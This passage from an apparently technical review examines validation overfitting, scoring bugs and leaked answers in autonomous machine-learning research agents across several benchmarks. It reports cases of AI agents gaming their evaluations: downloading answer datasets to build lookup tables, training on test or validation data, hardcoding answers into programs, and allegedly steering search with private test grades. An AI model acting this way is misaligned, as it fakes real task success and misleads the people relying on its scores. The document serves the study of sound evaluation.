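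Brilliantov and colleagues suggest something similar for a comparison on 29 competitions. The single session lost only 1.9 points of percentile rank, the least of any method, presumably because it used the same validation procedure throughout. The largest loss, 6.8 points, came from a method that starts a new session each time without passing on earlier results. If adaptation to earlier scores were the main cause of selection loss, this method should have lost relatively little. Independent sessions also produce more varied candidates, which gives an oracle more chances to find one that scores well by luck. Brilliantov and colleagues accept that some of the loss is unavoidable because of noise.

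The single session's loss of 4.7 medal points is about half of what Toledo and colleagues measured, but this doesn't establish that newer agents choose better. The competitions differ, and Malena's oracle was limited to files the agent had registered, while the 2025 oracle covered every script in the search.

### Score gaps in FML-bench

Oracle results measure selection loss, but not the gap between the submitted solution's validation and test scores. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on 18 machine learning research tasks, such as defending a model against poisoned training data. Six agents, including AIDE and the tree-search agent of Toledo and colleagues, each made three runs of 100 steps per task with GPT-5.4, for a total of 324 runs. The benchmark's software computed both scores, which rules out many of the scoring errors that an agent's own code can introduce.

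Zou and colleagues express each score as an improvement over the task's starting solution, usually as a share of the metric's range, so raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65 counts as 0.05. The average difference between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045 across the agents, while their average test improvements ranged from 0.132 to 0.193. If they measure each improvement from the starting solution's score on the same data split, this difference is a form of excess gap, with the starting solution as the reference.

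However, these averages use absolute differences, so they would be positive even if the differences were pure noise, with validation scores too high in half the runs and too low in the other half. Zou and colleagues also count any result below the starting solution as zero, which hides part of the gap when a solution looks better on validation data but is much worse on test data. Three of the 18 tasks use metrics with no natural worst value, so they are on a different scale from the rest.

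Across all runs, the size of the gap between validation and test scores had no significant relationship with the final test improvement (a rank correlation of 0.097, p = 0.08). But for Autoresearch, a greedy agent that keeps any change that raises the validation score, the gap was larger relative to the test improvement on tasks where the agents found improvements less easily. On the nine easier tasks, its average gap was 0.044 and its test improvement was 0.349. On the nine harder tasks, its average gap was 0.023, about two thirds of its test improvement of 0.035.

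## Telling overfitting from an unreliable validation score

Two different problems can make a validation score rise while the hidden-test score stays the same. The agent may have fitted its solutions to the validation examples, in which case the score is measured correctly but the examples are no longer representative. Or the score may be wrong because of a bug in the scoring code, a lucky split of the data, or inputs that contain the answer. More validation data helps with overfitting and lucky splits, but it doesn't fix a bug.

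Toledo and colleagues blamed overfitting for the plateau in their agents' results and for the medals lost by choosing solutions on validation scores. In March 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta introduced a new agent, AIRA2, and blamed noisy evaluation instead. They have good evidence that unreliable scores do a lot of damage, but weaker evidence that the older agents did not overfit.

### A score the agent cannot compute

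AIRA2 runs eight language-model agents in parallel, each with its own GPU. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested it on the 30 competitions of MLE-bench-30, with three 72-hour runs per competition. The comparisons below use Gemini 3.0 Pro unless another model is named.

A central program, the orchestrator, stores every solution. Whenever an agent is free, the orchestrator gives it one earlier solution to improve or, 15% of the time, two to combine. It picks them by rank. With N solutions, the one at rank r (1 is the best) has a probability proportional to

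(N − r + 1)^5

In a population of 100, the top-scoring solution has about a 6% chance of being picked next to work on, and the top ten together have a 47% chance. The choice depends only on rank, so a top solution that scores far above the rest is no more likely to be picked than one that is barely the best.

The scoring protocol, which the paper calls Hidden Consistent Evaluation, relies on the three-way split described earlier: 80% of the labelled data for training, plus a 10% search set and a 10% selection set whose labels the agents never see. It works like this:

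1. Before the search starts, the experimenters make the split once, at random. Every run uses the same one.
2. When an agent hands in a solution, the orchestrator runs it in a separate container and computes its score on the search set. The agent sees only that number, which also sets the solution's rank.
3. The same evaluation produces scores on the selection set and the hidden-test set. The search can't use the first, and neither the agents nor the orchestrator receive the second.
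4. When time runs out, the solution with the best selection-set score becomes the submission, without any retraining on the 20% held back.

For comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 without the protocol. Each agent then made its own split (for example, five-fold cross-validation), wrote its own scoring code and reported the result, as in AIDE and the 2025 agents.

### Results with and without the protocol

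| Measure | Protocol | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank | with | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank | without | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Medal rate | with | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Medal rate | without | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Gold medals | with | 20.0% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Gold medals | without | 12.9% | 30.7% | 32.7% |

Based on these averages, the protocol improved percentile rank by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, but the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Uneven numbers of runs may explain the difference. The medal rates with the protocol are fractions of 90 runs, as expected for 30 competitions with three runs each, but the rates without it only fit a total of 101 runs (46.5% is 47 of 101). Some competitions must therefore have had extra runs, so an average over runs would differ from an average over competitions. With either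 set of figures, the benefit is between two and four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Without the protocol, performance plateaued between 24 and 72 hours, although the paper describes it as peaking early and then degrading. Mean percentile rank fell by half a point, with a standard error of more than 4 on each mean, and the number of medals rose by one.

The timing also fits poorly with slow overfitting, which should do little harm in the first hours and more later. After three hours, AIRA2 was already 16.5 points worse without the protocol than with it. Most of the harm therefore came early, and the difference grew later mainly because the runs with the protocol kept improving.

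The losses were also uneven. After 24 hours, AIRA2 won gold almost as often without the protocol as with it, but it won far fewer medals overall. The standard errors also suggest uneven losses. If they were calculated from individual runs, percentile ranks had a standard deviation of about 42 points without the protocol and 33 with it. On a scale from 0 to 100, a standard deviation of 42 means that many runs finished near the top and many others near the bottom.

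A few disastrous submissions would produce this pattern. If false scores led agents to submit a last-place solution instead of an average one, this would have to happen in about 21% of runs to lower the average by 15 points at 24 hours, and in 26% to lower it by 19.7 points at 72 hours. If the submitted solution typically ranked at the 30th percentile, the shares would be 36% and 43%. These figures are rough. Agents that made their own splits may have trained on more data, which would have helped their best solutions and could also explain the gold medals.

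### The argument for noise

With the protocol in place, choosing by the selection set gave a percentile rank about 4 points worse than oracle selection at 24 hours. The gap was slightly smaller at 72 hours. Brilliantov and colleagues found a similar loss, 2.8 to 4.0 points, for most of their set-ups. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then asked whether the remaining loss came from overfitting to the search set.

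The paper argues that if the agents had been overfitting, solutions chosen by their search-set scores would have got worse on the hidden test as the search went on. Choosing by the untouched selection set would also have done clearly better. Instead, test performance kept rising even when the search set decided the submission, and the two ways of choosing gave nearly the same results. The paper concludes that the earlier decline came from inconsistent evaluation, but cautions that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

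Results for individual competitions support the claim of steady progress. Between 24 and 72 hours, AIRA2's average percentile rank rose in 24 of the 30 competitions, stayed the same in four and fell by about 2 points in each of the other two. In a competition on rating pet photographs, it rose from 63 to 89. Each run used eight GPUs for 72 hours (576 GPU-hours), nearly five times as much compute as the longest runs in the 2025 study.

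In a comparison made for another purpose, AIRA2 tested agents that kept the protocol but wrote every solution from scratch, without seeing earlier ones. AIRA2 then chose the best solution by its selection-set score. This version reached a percentile rank of 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72, which was 7.8 and 10.8 points lower than when agents built on earlier search-set scores. Any fitting to the search set therefore lowered the rank by less than the real improvements raised it. The from-scratch version also beat the full search with unreliable scores (56.8 and 56.3), although by only about one and a half standard errors.

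This is good evidence that overfitting did not stop AIRA2 from improving under the protocol. But the hidden-test score can rise while the gap between it and the search score grows. This would happen if an agent gained two points on the search set for every point on the hidden test. When Schröder and colleagues compared two tuning methods, Bayesian optimization overfitted more than random search but still chose better models.

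The comparison between the search set and the selection set also tests only the final choice, not whether the search went in the wrong direction. Both sets are used to choose from the same pool of solutions, all descended from ancestors that did well on the search set. If the whole population had drifted towards the quirks of the search set, even an untouched selection set could only identify the best of those solutions.

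A more direct test is available. The search set and the selection set are random draws from the same data. For the solution s with the best search-set score,

search-set score of s − selection-set score of s

therefore estimates how much selection and adaptation together have inflated the score. The part due to ordinary luck should grow only slowly with the number of solutions, as in the earlier calculations. A faster rise would point to adaptive overfitting. AIRA2 computes both scores for every solution it evaluates, so the test would not need any new runs.

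### Several changes at once

The main difficulty is that Hambardzumyan and colleagues looked for overfitting in agents that could not see the validation labels, then drew a conclusion about older agents that could. The 2025 agents had every validation label in their training files, so they could inspect the examples they got wrong or tune a threshold until the score went up. The protocol removes those opportunities along with the noise, so the protocol itself may have prevented overfitting.

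| What the protocol changed | Problem it could remove | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed split for all solutions | Lucky splits, scores that are not comparable | No |
| Scoring outside the agent's code | Bugs, misread output, gamed scores | No |
| Hidden validation labels | Fitting to known examples, features built from the answer | No |
| Separate set for the final choice | Luck and overfitting in the final choice | Yes, with little effect |

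The first three changes together therefore account for almost all of the 15 to 20 points, but the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Lucky splits look like the least likely of the three explanations. In separate tuning experiments by Schneider and colleagues, using a new random split for every candidate widened the score gap but slightly improved the choice among candidates. Those experiments used a single validation method throughout, whereas an agent may score one solution by cross-validation and the next on a small holdout set, and switching methods this way is worse. Still, ordinary variation between splits seems unlikely to send so many runs to the bottom of the leaderboard, while bugs and leaked answers easily could.

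Speed may also explain some of the lead that agents under the protocol had at three hours. Five-fold cross-validation trains a model five times to produce one score, while a fixed split trains it once. These agents could have used the saved time to try more solutions or larger models.

Choosing submissions by an agent's own validation scores may not always hurt results this much. CobraAgent, the strongest competing system in the paper, reached a percentile rank of 72.7 after 24 hours and won medals in 78.9% of runs. Its developer, Dalpha, says it chose submissions using only the agent's internal cross-validation scores, so careful cross-validation can evidently work. AIRA2, with the protocol and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a higher percentile rank (81.5) but won medals in fewer runs (72.2%), despite having eight GPUs. The two systems differ in so many other ways that the comparison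 doesn't show how much AIRA2's protocol would improve CobraAgent's results.

To separate the causes, an experimenter could let the agents keep their labels and splits but have outside code compute the official metric on each agent's validation predictions. If this recovered most of the 15 points, scoring errors were responsible. Otherwise, the next test would be to hide the labels from the agents.

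### Scoring bugs

Hambardzumyan and colleagues document one bug in detail. In the competition, models predict the probability that people preferred chatbot A's answer, chatbot B's answer, or neither. The metric is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A model that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10. A perfect score is 0, which no real model could get on a task like this.

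One agent's script got a score of exactly 0 because its labels didn't match. Its code had turned the correct outcomes into text labels such as "winner_model_a", but the call to the scoring function listed the possible labels as 0, 1 and 2. With no matching outcomes to add up, the function returned 0 without an error message, and would have done so for any predictions.

Once such a solution exists, no solution with a valid score can beat it. A greedy agent will keep editing the broken script. AIRA2's rank-based search would mostly work on other solutions, since it rarely picks even the top-ranked one next, but without the protocol it would still submit the broken script, and any later improvements would be lost. This would produce a plateau like the one in the runs without the protocol, even without overfitting.

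An error this extreme is easy to catch, because a program could reject any log-loss of exactly 0. A bug that adds three points of accuracy would be much harder to notice. The chatbot competition is not one of the 30 in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' comparison, so their example illustrates how a run can fail but is not evidence of how often runs in the comparison failed.

### Leaked answers

A score can also be wrong even when the scoring code is correct. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, describe an agent from Google that searches the web for suitable models, finds which part of a script affects the score most, and works on improving that part. They noticed that the language model's scripts sometimes used information that would not be available for new data, so they added a leakage checker. Before any script runs, the checker extracts the data-preparation code, and a language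 model examines it for leaks. If the model finds one, it rewrites the code, and the new version replaces the original in the script.

Nam and colleagues show what the checker prevents by reporting results without it from the Spaceship Titanic competition. As the agent refined its solution, validation accuracy rose from 0.8188 to 0.8677, while test accuracy fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343. The score gap grew from 1.6 points to 13.3, an excess gap of 11.8 points relative to the starting solution. The agent had built input features from the column it was supposed to predict. Those features predicted well on the validation data, where the column was filled in, but were useless on the test data, where it was missing.

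This looks just like severe overfitting to anyone who sees only the two curves. Nam and colleagues report this failure in only one competition and do not measure how many medals the checker saves overall, so their example is evidence of how large the effect can be but not of how common it is.

The same paper describes a different kind of leak, in which a script filled in missing values with medians computed from the training and test data together. The checker changed it to use only the training data. Medians of the test inputs contain no information about the test labels, so this leak would hardly affect the validation score. If anything, it might slightly improve the hidden-test score and narrow the gap.

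The checker examines only the data-preparation block, so it would miss a leak elsewhere in the script, and the language model can make mistakes even within that block. AIRA2's protocol handles features built from the labels more simply. It withholds the search set's labels, so a script that needs them will crash or score badly while the agent is still searching.

Hiding the test labels does little good if agents can find the answers online. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, which has 20 tasks taken from recent machine learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they read the code of the solutions, they found problems in five of the 11. For FinQA, which asks questions about financial reports, an agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published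 best of 0.78. For a task about identifying what pronouns refer to, agents had trained on a public validation split that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set.

In such cases the validation and hidden-test scores can both be high and agree closely, so a small gap doesn't show that a solution is sound. MLE-bench has such leaks too. Chan and colleagues list three competitions among AIRA2's 30 where files that the agent can read give away the test answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. In one, which involves locating smartphones, AIRA2's results with Gemini 3.1 Pro are consistent with one run finishing first and two finishing near the bottom. The top run may have found the leak or a much better method. These leaks were available with and without the protocol, so they probably explain little of the difference between the two.

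### Hidden-test grades during the search

As an experiment, the 2025 study let its agents use hidden-test scores to guide their search. Some results on the MLE-bench leaderboard were also obtained this way, or are alleged to have been.

*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) submitted results for LoongFlow, an evolutionary agent, in February 2026. A commenter objected that LoongFlow graded each new solution against the private test answers and used that grade to guide its search, and said the team had already acknowledged this. Another asked how anyone could check for this in agents with unpublished code. A benchmark maintainer replied that publishing code was not mandatory but that the leaderboard showed who had done so, and accepted the submission. The leaderboard now marks LoongFlow's 62.7% score as involving known leakage.

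A later complaint in the benchmark's code repository makes a similar allegation against Famou-Agent, a system from Baidu that also appears in AIRA2's comparison, under the name FM-Agent 2.0. According to the complaint, the only MLE-bench evaluator in the developers' published code grades every candidate on the private test set and calculates its fitness as

1 / (1 + e^(−x)) + b

Here x is the test score, with the sign flipped for error measures, and b is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term is always below 1, so any candidate with a medal would outrank every candidate without one.

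Baidu's team had earlier said that its feedback came only from a validation set it had split off independently. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, a promotional article, also says that the agent reached its best score, 64.4%, without private feedback. The leaderboard had no leakage mark against Famou-Agent in April 2026, but this is weak evidence because the marks depend on what developers declare. The allegation is unproven. The example code in the public repository may not be the code that produced the leaderboard results, and the developers have since emptied the repository, according to the complaint.

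The same complaint also mentions a milder practice in another entry, KAPSO, whose developers openly state that a run stops as soon as the official grader awards it a medal. This is close to oracle selection, because a run succeeds if any of its solutions earns a medal, whatever that solution's validation score.

Such feedback could give an agent a large advantage. In experiments by Toledo and colleagues, searching with test scores raised medal rates by 9.4 to 16.6 points, while only about 5 points separated the four best unmarked entries on the leaderboard in April 2026. An agent that searches this way would also appear to have no generalization problem, because its validation score is its hidden-test score, so the score gap and the selection loss are both zero.

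The organisers have since asked developers to be more explicit. In a May 2026 submission, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) begins by declaring that the agent received no signals from the hidden-test set during its runs, and also mentions that the benchmark had stopped accepting new results in late April. Such a declaration is still only the developer's word, and according to the complaint, only 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard had enough published code for an outsider to check.

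## Gaps when agents see only scores, and when they see the validation examples

AIRA2's protocol simultaneously fixed the split, moved scoring out of the agents' code and hid the validation labels. Bertran and colleagues varied how much an agent could learn about the validation data. Some agents got a score for each model, some got a single bit, and some could read the validation examples. The gaps between validation and hidden-test scores stayed small for agents that got a score or a bit. The agents that could read the examples were also told to maximize the score no matter what. They trained on the examples, and many of their validation scores were more than 10% better than their hidden-test scores.

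### Eight tasks with score-only feedback

Every agent was an instance of Claude Opus running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The main agent, the explorer, edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it to an evaluation program that returned one number. It kept the change if the number improved and undid it otherwise. Its instructions were to try a range of approaches and choose among them using the metric. An explorer made as many as several hundred attempts at a task, and each training run on GPUs was limited to 5 to 10 minutes.

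| Task | Measure | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census data (Folktables) | accuracy | 50,000 |
| Synthetic gene-expression data | accuracy | 20,000 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | accuracy | 20,000 |
| CIFAR-10 images | accuracy | 5,000 |
| ImageNet photographs | accuracy | 25,000 |
| Removing noise from CIFAR-100 images | squared error | 5,000 |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred | log-loss | 5,000 |
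| Language modelling on Wikipedia text (WikiText-103) | bits per byte | 5 million tokens |

Each task's hidden-test set was the same size as its validation set. The two sets were separate stretches of one corpus for WikiText-103 and random halves of one pool for the other tasks, so the hidden set could be harder only by chance.

On all eight tasks, the explorer's validation and hidden-test results stayed close throughout the search. The large validation sets make this less surprising. At 94% accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, one standard error is 0.34 points, so the best of 300 unrelated, equally good models would score only about 1 point above its true accuracy. On the census task, the same calculation gives half a point. The results still rule out overfitting as severe as Blum and Hardt's attack produces.

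### Rebuilding a strategy from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues think the gaps were small because successful strategies are short. An expert might need only one line to describe a strategy, giving the type of network, the optimizer and a few settings. That description is too short to encode the quirks of thousands of validation examples, however many scores the explorer saw before choosing the strategy.

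To test this, they had a second agent, the compressor, read the explorer's logs and best script and describe the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A fresh agent, the reproducer, then rebuilt the strategy from that description and the training data. It had no access to the validation set, the explorer's code or the logs, and was told not to do any tuning. One 64-token description for the sentiment task specified a small pretrained language model and its learning rate, weight decay and batch size. For WikiText-103, the compressor used a dense shorthand that only a specialist could read.

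They repeated this at each of the 41 checkpoints where an explorer had reached a new best validation score. At 38 of them, the reproducer's validation score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's. The count was the same for 32 and 64 tokens. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

But a 5% tolerance amounts to 4.7 points at an accuracy of 94%, far more than the gaps in question. Bertran and colleagues also ran reproducers with an empty description, which reached 91.1% on the sentiment task and 79.2% on the census task. The best models scored about 94.3% and 81.9%, so a reproducer given no information about the strategy would have passed the test on both. Eight of the 38 matches come from these two tasks.

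The gene-expression task is more informative because an empty description gave 61.8%, compared with about 75% for the best model, so a reproducer could match the later checkpoints only by learning something from the description. Bertran and colleagues also shortened one WikiText-103 strategy, with about 30 non-standard choices, from 64 tokens down to 4, and gave each version to five reproducers. The hidden-test loss did not get worse until the description fell below 16 tokens. The 8-token version omitted the batch size and two details of the network, and its results were much worse.

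### One bit of feedback

In another experiment, the evaluation program showed the explorer only whether each model had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which reveals some scores. A run ended after 50 tries or seven improvements, whichever came first.

On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed explorers with numerical scores on the hidden test. The agents apparently made little use of the exact numbers. Many of their choices were between quite different methods, where it was enough to know which was better.

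One-bit feedback also makes it possible to prove a limit on the gap. Blum and Hardt start from a bound that covers only a list of models fixed in advance, whereas an explorer's later models depend on the replies to earlier ones. Those replies are all the explorer knows about the validation set, so with the same training data and random seeds, the same replies always lead to the same model. One could therefore list every possible sequence of replies, and the model each would produce, without looking at any validation examples. The bound then applies to the models on that list.

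Let T be the maximum number of tries. The first reply is always "improved", because there is no earlier model to beat. By the time of improvement number j, the other j − 1 improvements have occurred somewhere among the remaining T − 1 tries. The number of possible sequences is therefore at most

N = (T − 1)! / [(j − 1)! (T − j)!]

With n validation examples, the chance that any of these N models has a validation accuracy more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2N exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the chance of failure that the experimenter will accept at that improvement, and solving for ε gives

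ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

Bertran and colleagues accepted a total failure chance of 5% and divided it equally among the seven possible improvements, so δ = 0.05/7, or about 0.0071. With T = 50 and n = 5,000:

| Improvement | Possible sequences, N | ln(2N/δ) | Limit on the error, ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5.6 | 2.4 points |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 15.5 | 3.9 points |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 22.1 | 4.7 points |

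The limit only doubles as N grows to 14 million, because it depends on the logarithm of N. The same counting method gives a much weaker limit for numerical scores. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so 49 replies could form 5,001⁴⁹ sequences, and ε would be about 21 points. For a 32-token description with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit for the reproducer's model would be about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their bound for descriptions is loose, so the evidence that short descriptions prevent overfitting comes from the experiments.

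The formula applies to measures with a fixed range, such as accuracy, and only if the experimenter caps the number of tries and improvements beforehand. A sharper version gives tighter limits for accuracies far from 50%. For the final CIFAR-10 model, it places the true accuracy between 2.5 points below the validation score and 2.0 points above. Across the five classification tasks and all checkpoints, the limits were about 0.6 to 2.5 points from the validation score.

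The gaps on those five tasks ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. A gap of 1.9 points is larger than chance would normally produce at the final accuracies, where selecting the best of 50 unrelated models adds at most about 0.8 points and the hidden set's sampling error is at most about 0.3. An early, less accurate model could more easily show such a gap because its scores are noisier. The cap on improvements helped keep the gaps small by ending the runs on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where a longer search would have had more chances to overfit.

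*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) makes a similar counting argument for agents that change their stored skills only when the change passes a check on a validation set. Only accepted changes have any effect, so the agent can reach only a finite number of states, and the validation set can safely be reused.

### When agents could read the validation examples

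If short strategies explain the small gaps, gains that come from the validation examples should disappear when a fresh agent rebuilds the strategy. Bertran and colleagues tested this by putting the validation examples and their labels in the explorer's workspace. They told the explorer that its only objective was to maximize validation accuracy, that past agents had done very well, and that it should keep pushing.

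The explorers responded by training on the validation data. On the CIFAR-10, sentiment and chatbot-preference tasks, they fine-tuned their models on it. On the census and gene-expression tasks, they added it to the training set, and on ImageNet they added multiple copies of it. On the language-modelling and noise-removal tasks, they added a second training phase that used only validation data.

At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden-test score. The percentage is relative, so a model with 80% accuracy on hidden data would need more than 88% on validation data to be included in the 38. Validation scores often kept rising after hidden-test scores levelled off or began to fall.

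Reproducers then rebuilt the strategies from 128-token descriptions, ignoring any advice to use validation data. Bertran and colleagues flagged a checkpoint when the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This rule flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

The perfect detection rate was nearly guaranteed. A reproducer that never saw the validation set should score about the same on validation and hidden data. For even one of the 38 checkpoints to go unflagged, the reproducer would have had to beat the explorer's hidden-test score by nearly 5%. The test has not been tried on harder cases, such as an agent that gained 2 or 3 points by tuning to the validation set. Some of the six false alarms may be correct flags, because a checkpoint with a gap of 8% counted as honest.

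The low false-alarm rate is the more useful result because it means a fresh agent could usually rebuild an honest strategy. A failed rebuild is therefore a reasonable warning sign when no hidden set is available.

### What changed besides access

The gaps differ greatly between the two conditions, but access to the validation examples was not all that changed. The prompt changed on every task, and Bertran and colleagues also cut the validation sets to 5,000 examples for the census and sentiment tasks, 1,000 for gene expression, 500 for ImageNet and 200 for CIFAR-10. They list label noise in the training and validation data as a further condition for two tasks, at 8% for gene expression and 10% for CIFAR-10.

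These changes make large gaps more likely. With 200 validation images, selecting the best of 100 unrelated models of 90% accuracy would inflate the score by about 5 points, even without any misuse. Wrong labels allow an even larger gap, because a model can match them only by memorizing them.

The misuse didn't require small sets or noisy labels, though. On the language-modelling, chatbot-preference and noise-removal tasks, only the prompt and the access changed, and the explorers still trained on the validation data. Access was necessary, because an agent can't train on examples it doesn't have. The experiment doesn't show whether access would lead to misuse without the pressure.

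*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer from work on a real product. The researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write a program that identifies the Quran verses in a noisy speech transcript and splits the transcript by verse. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments, and kept any change that lowered an error score. There was no hidden set, and the scoring program printed the correct verse numbers after each mistake. The researchers didn't tell the agents to put the score above everything else, and asked them to choose the simpler of two equally good solutions.

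Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into each of its final programs. One program mapped a garbled transcript directly to its answer. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote no verse numbers into its programs and stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. Codex's average error was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078. Under the same instructions, access to the answers therefore led to memorization in Codex but not in Claude Code. Three runs per agent on one task can't show whether this is a lasting difference between the two products.

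Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the study with 151 recordings for the agents to work on and 107 hidden ones. They also stopped printing the correct answers, told the agents about the hidden set, and isolated the runs from one another. Neither agent wrote in any verse numbers. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't show which of the four changes mattered, because they made them all at once.

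The gap, here hidden-test error minus visible error, averaged 0.052 for Claude and 0.231 for Codex. Nearly all of that difference comes from one recording. The hidden set had only two recordings that were not recitations, and one Codex program mistook one of them for a recitation, which added 0.5 to its error. Without that penalty, Codex's average gap is about 0.064. Codex's programs also made fewer errors than Claude's in finding and splitting verses on hidden recordings (0.085 versus 0.121), even though Codex had reached a much lower visible error.

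The true effect of tuning may be larger than these gaps suggest. In three additional runs, the coding tool Cursor tried only five to nine experiments per run and produced weaker programs. These programs all did better on the hidden recordings than on the visible ones, by 0.06 to 0.08. If that is because the hidden recordings were easier, correcting for the difference would about double the gaps for Claude and Codex.

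Hiding the validation examples can slow an agent down. *RoboPhD* (2026) describes optimization loops that return only an average validation score, withholding details of individual failures to avoid overfitting. With a budget of 1,500 evaluations, one of these loops, GEPA, could try about 7 candidates when the validation set had 200 examples and about 13 when it had 100. The smaller set gave better test scores in all eight comparisons across GEPA and a similar loop. With so few evaluations, a validation set large enough to keep the gap small may leave too few tries to find a good solution.

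### Test data the language model may already know

The one-bit bound and the 32-token test both assume that the agent learns about the validation set only through the feedback, but a language model may also have learned about it in pretraining. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this mattered. The explorers improved over many tries instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when their descriptions became very short. Neither should have happened if Claude had known the winning strategy all along.

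This is evidence against wholesale recall but not against weaker influences. A language model has learned recipes that came out of a decade of tuning on the CIFAR-10 test images, and a 32-token description can specify one by name. The recipe's information about those test images then comes from the literature, not from the 32 tokens.

This kind of contamination can't be detected from the score gap. For CIFAR-10, the validation and hidden sets are halves of the public test set, so a recipe that suits that test set raises both scores equally. Detecting it would require new images, and Bertran and colleagues suggest using datasets collected after the language model's training ended.

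Validation and hidden-test results stayed close on the gene-expression task too. This result is the best evidence against contamination, because the task's data are synthetic and the language model is unlikely to have seen them. On ImageNet, Bertran and colleagues also banned pretrained networks, which might have been trained on the validation images.

### Language-model training loops on new data and larger models

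In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent experiment with the training of a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, Fortune (2026) reports. The same 20 changes cut a larger model's training time by 11%. Karpathy's project for training small models, nanochat, measures training time as the hours needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a separate benchmark. The agent had selected changes by validation loss, so changes that only fitted the validation text would probably not have reduced this time. But the 11% doesn't show how much of the small model's gain carried over to the larger one.

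*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) reports a similar success. The experimenters combined discoveries that agents had made in small searches and adapted them for a further training run. Loss on held-out text fell from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte at essentially the same model size. The adaptation may account for some of that improvement.

Other findings have reversed when the model and dataset changed. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned a network with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and then moved to one with 22 million on CIFAR-100. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on the small network but raised it by 0.77 points on the large one. The agent kept its old settings and did not recheck them until a person prompted it. A reversal like this is not evidence of overfitting to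 particular validation examples, because the first result could have been correct for CIFAR-10.

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain carries over to other text. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the changes in a loop like Karpathy's, run for 300 steps on a model with 124 million parameters. Validation loss fell by 0.142 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Loss on text from two other sources fell by only 0.058 nats per token, 41% as much. In three other tasks (instruction-following, mathematical reasoning and prompt-writing), between 38% and 49% of the gain carried over.

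He and colleagues describe this as overfitting, but the new test data came from different sources, and a real improvement on one kind of text may help less on another. A comparison in the same paper makes it less likely that the different sources fully explain the gap. In it, the loop drew changes at random from a fixed collection that the language model had written at the start. This lowered validation loss by only 0.073 nats, but 78% of that, about 0.057 nats, carried over to the new test data. The adaptive loop gained nearly twice as much on the validation set but almost nothing more on the new data.

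He and colleagues also found that the agent kept proposing the same few kinds of change. When they steered it towards kinds it had neglected and blocked near-repeats, its average validation gain over the four tasks fell only slightly. The share of the gain that carried over to data the loop had never used rose from 41% to 67%. The original loop's extra gains could still be real improvements that work only on the kind of data it trained on. Scoring the final models on fresh text from the original source would distinguish this from overfitting to the validation examples.

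## Gaps when the hidden cases test something new

A lower score on new engineering cases can come from overfitting or from a difference in the cases, as in He and colleagues' experiments. For example, an engineer might tune a database on sample queries, and users might then send queries unlike any of the samples. In a large 2026 benchmark of such work, average score gaps on single tasks ranged from slightly below zero to 70 points out of 100. The two largest gaps came from tasks whose designers had intended the hidden cases to differ from the validation cases.

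### OWE-Bench

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 attempts in total. Only six of the tasks are machine learning, such as training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. Eight are software engineering, seven are scientific computing and five are physical engineering, such as designing an electric aircraft.

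Each task comes with a starting solution and some provided material, such as sample workloads, example machine parts or training data, which the agent can use however it likes. A separate program scores the submitted solution on hidden cases. Cole and colleagues also scored every submission on the provided cases with the same formula, and they call the difference the deployment gap. This is a score gap in which the score on the provided cases is the validation score. As in FML-bench, the benchmark's own software computes both scores. On a few tasks, including the aircraft design, the agent can't calculate its validation score.

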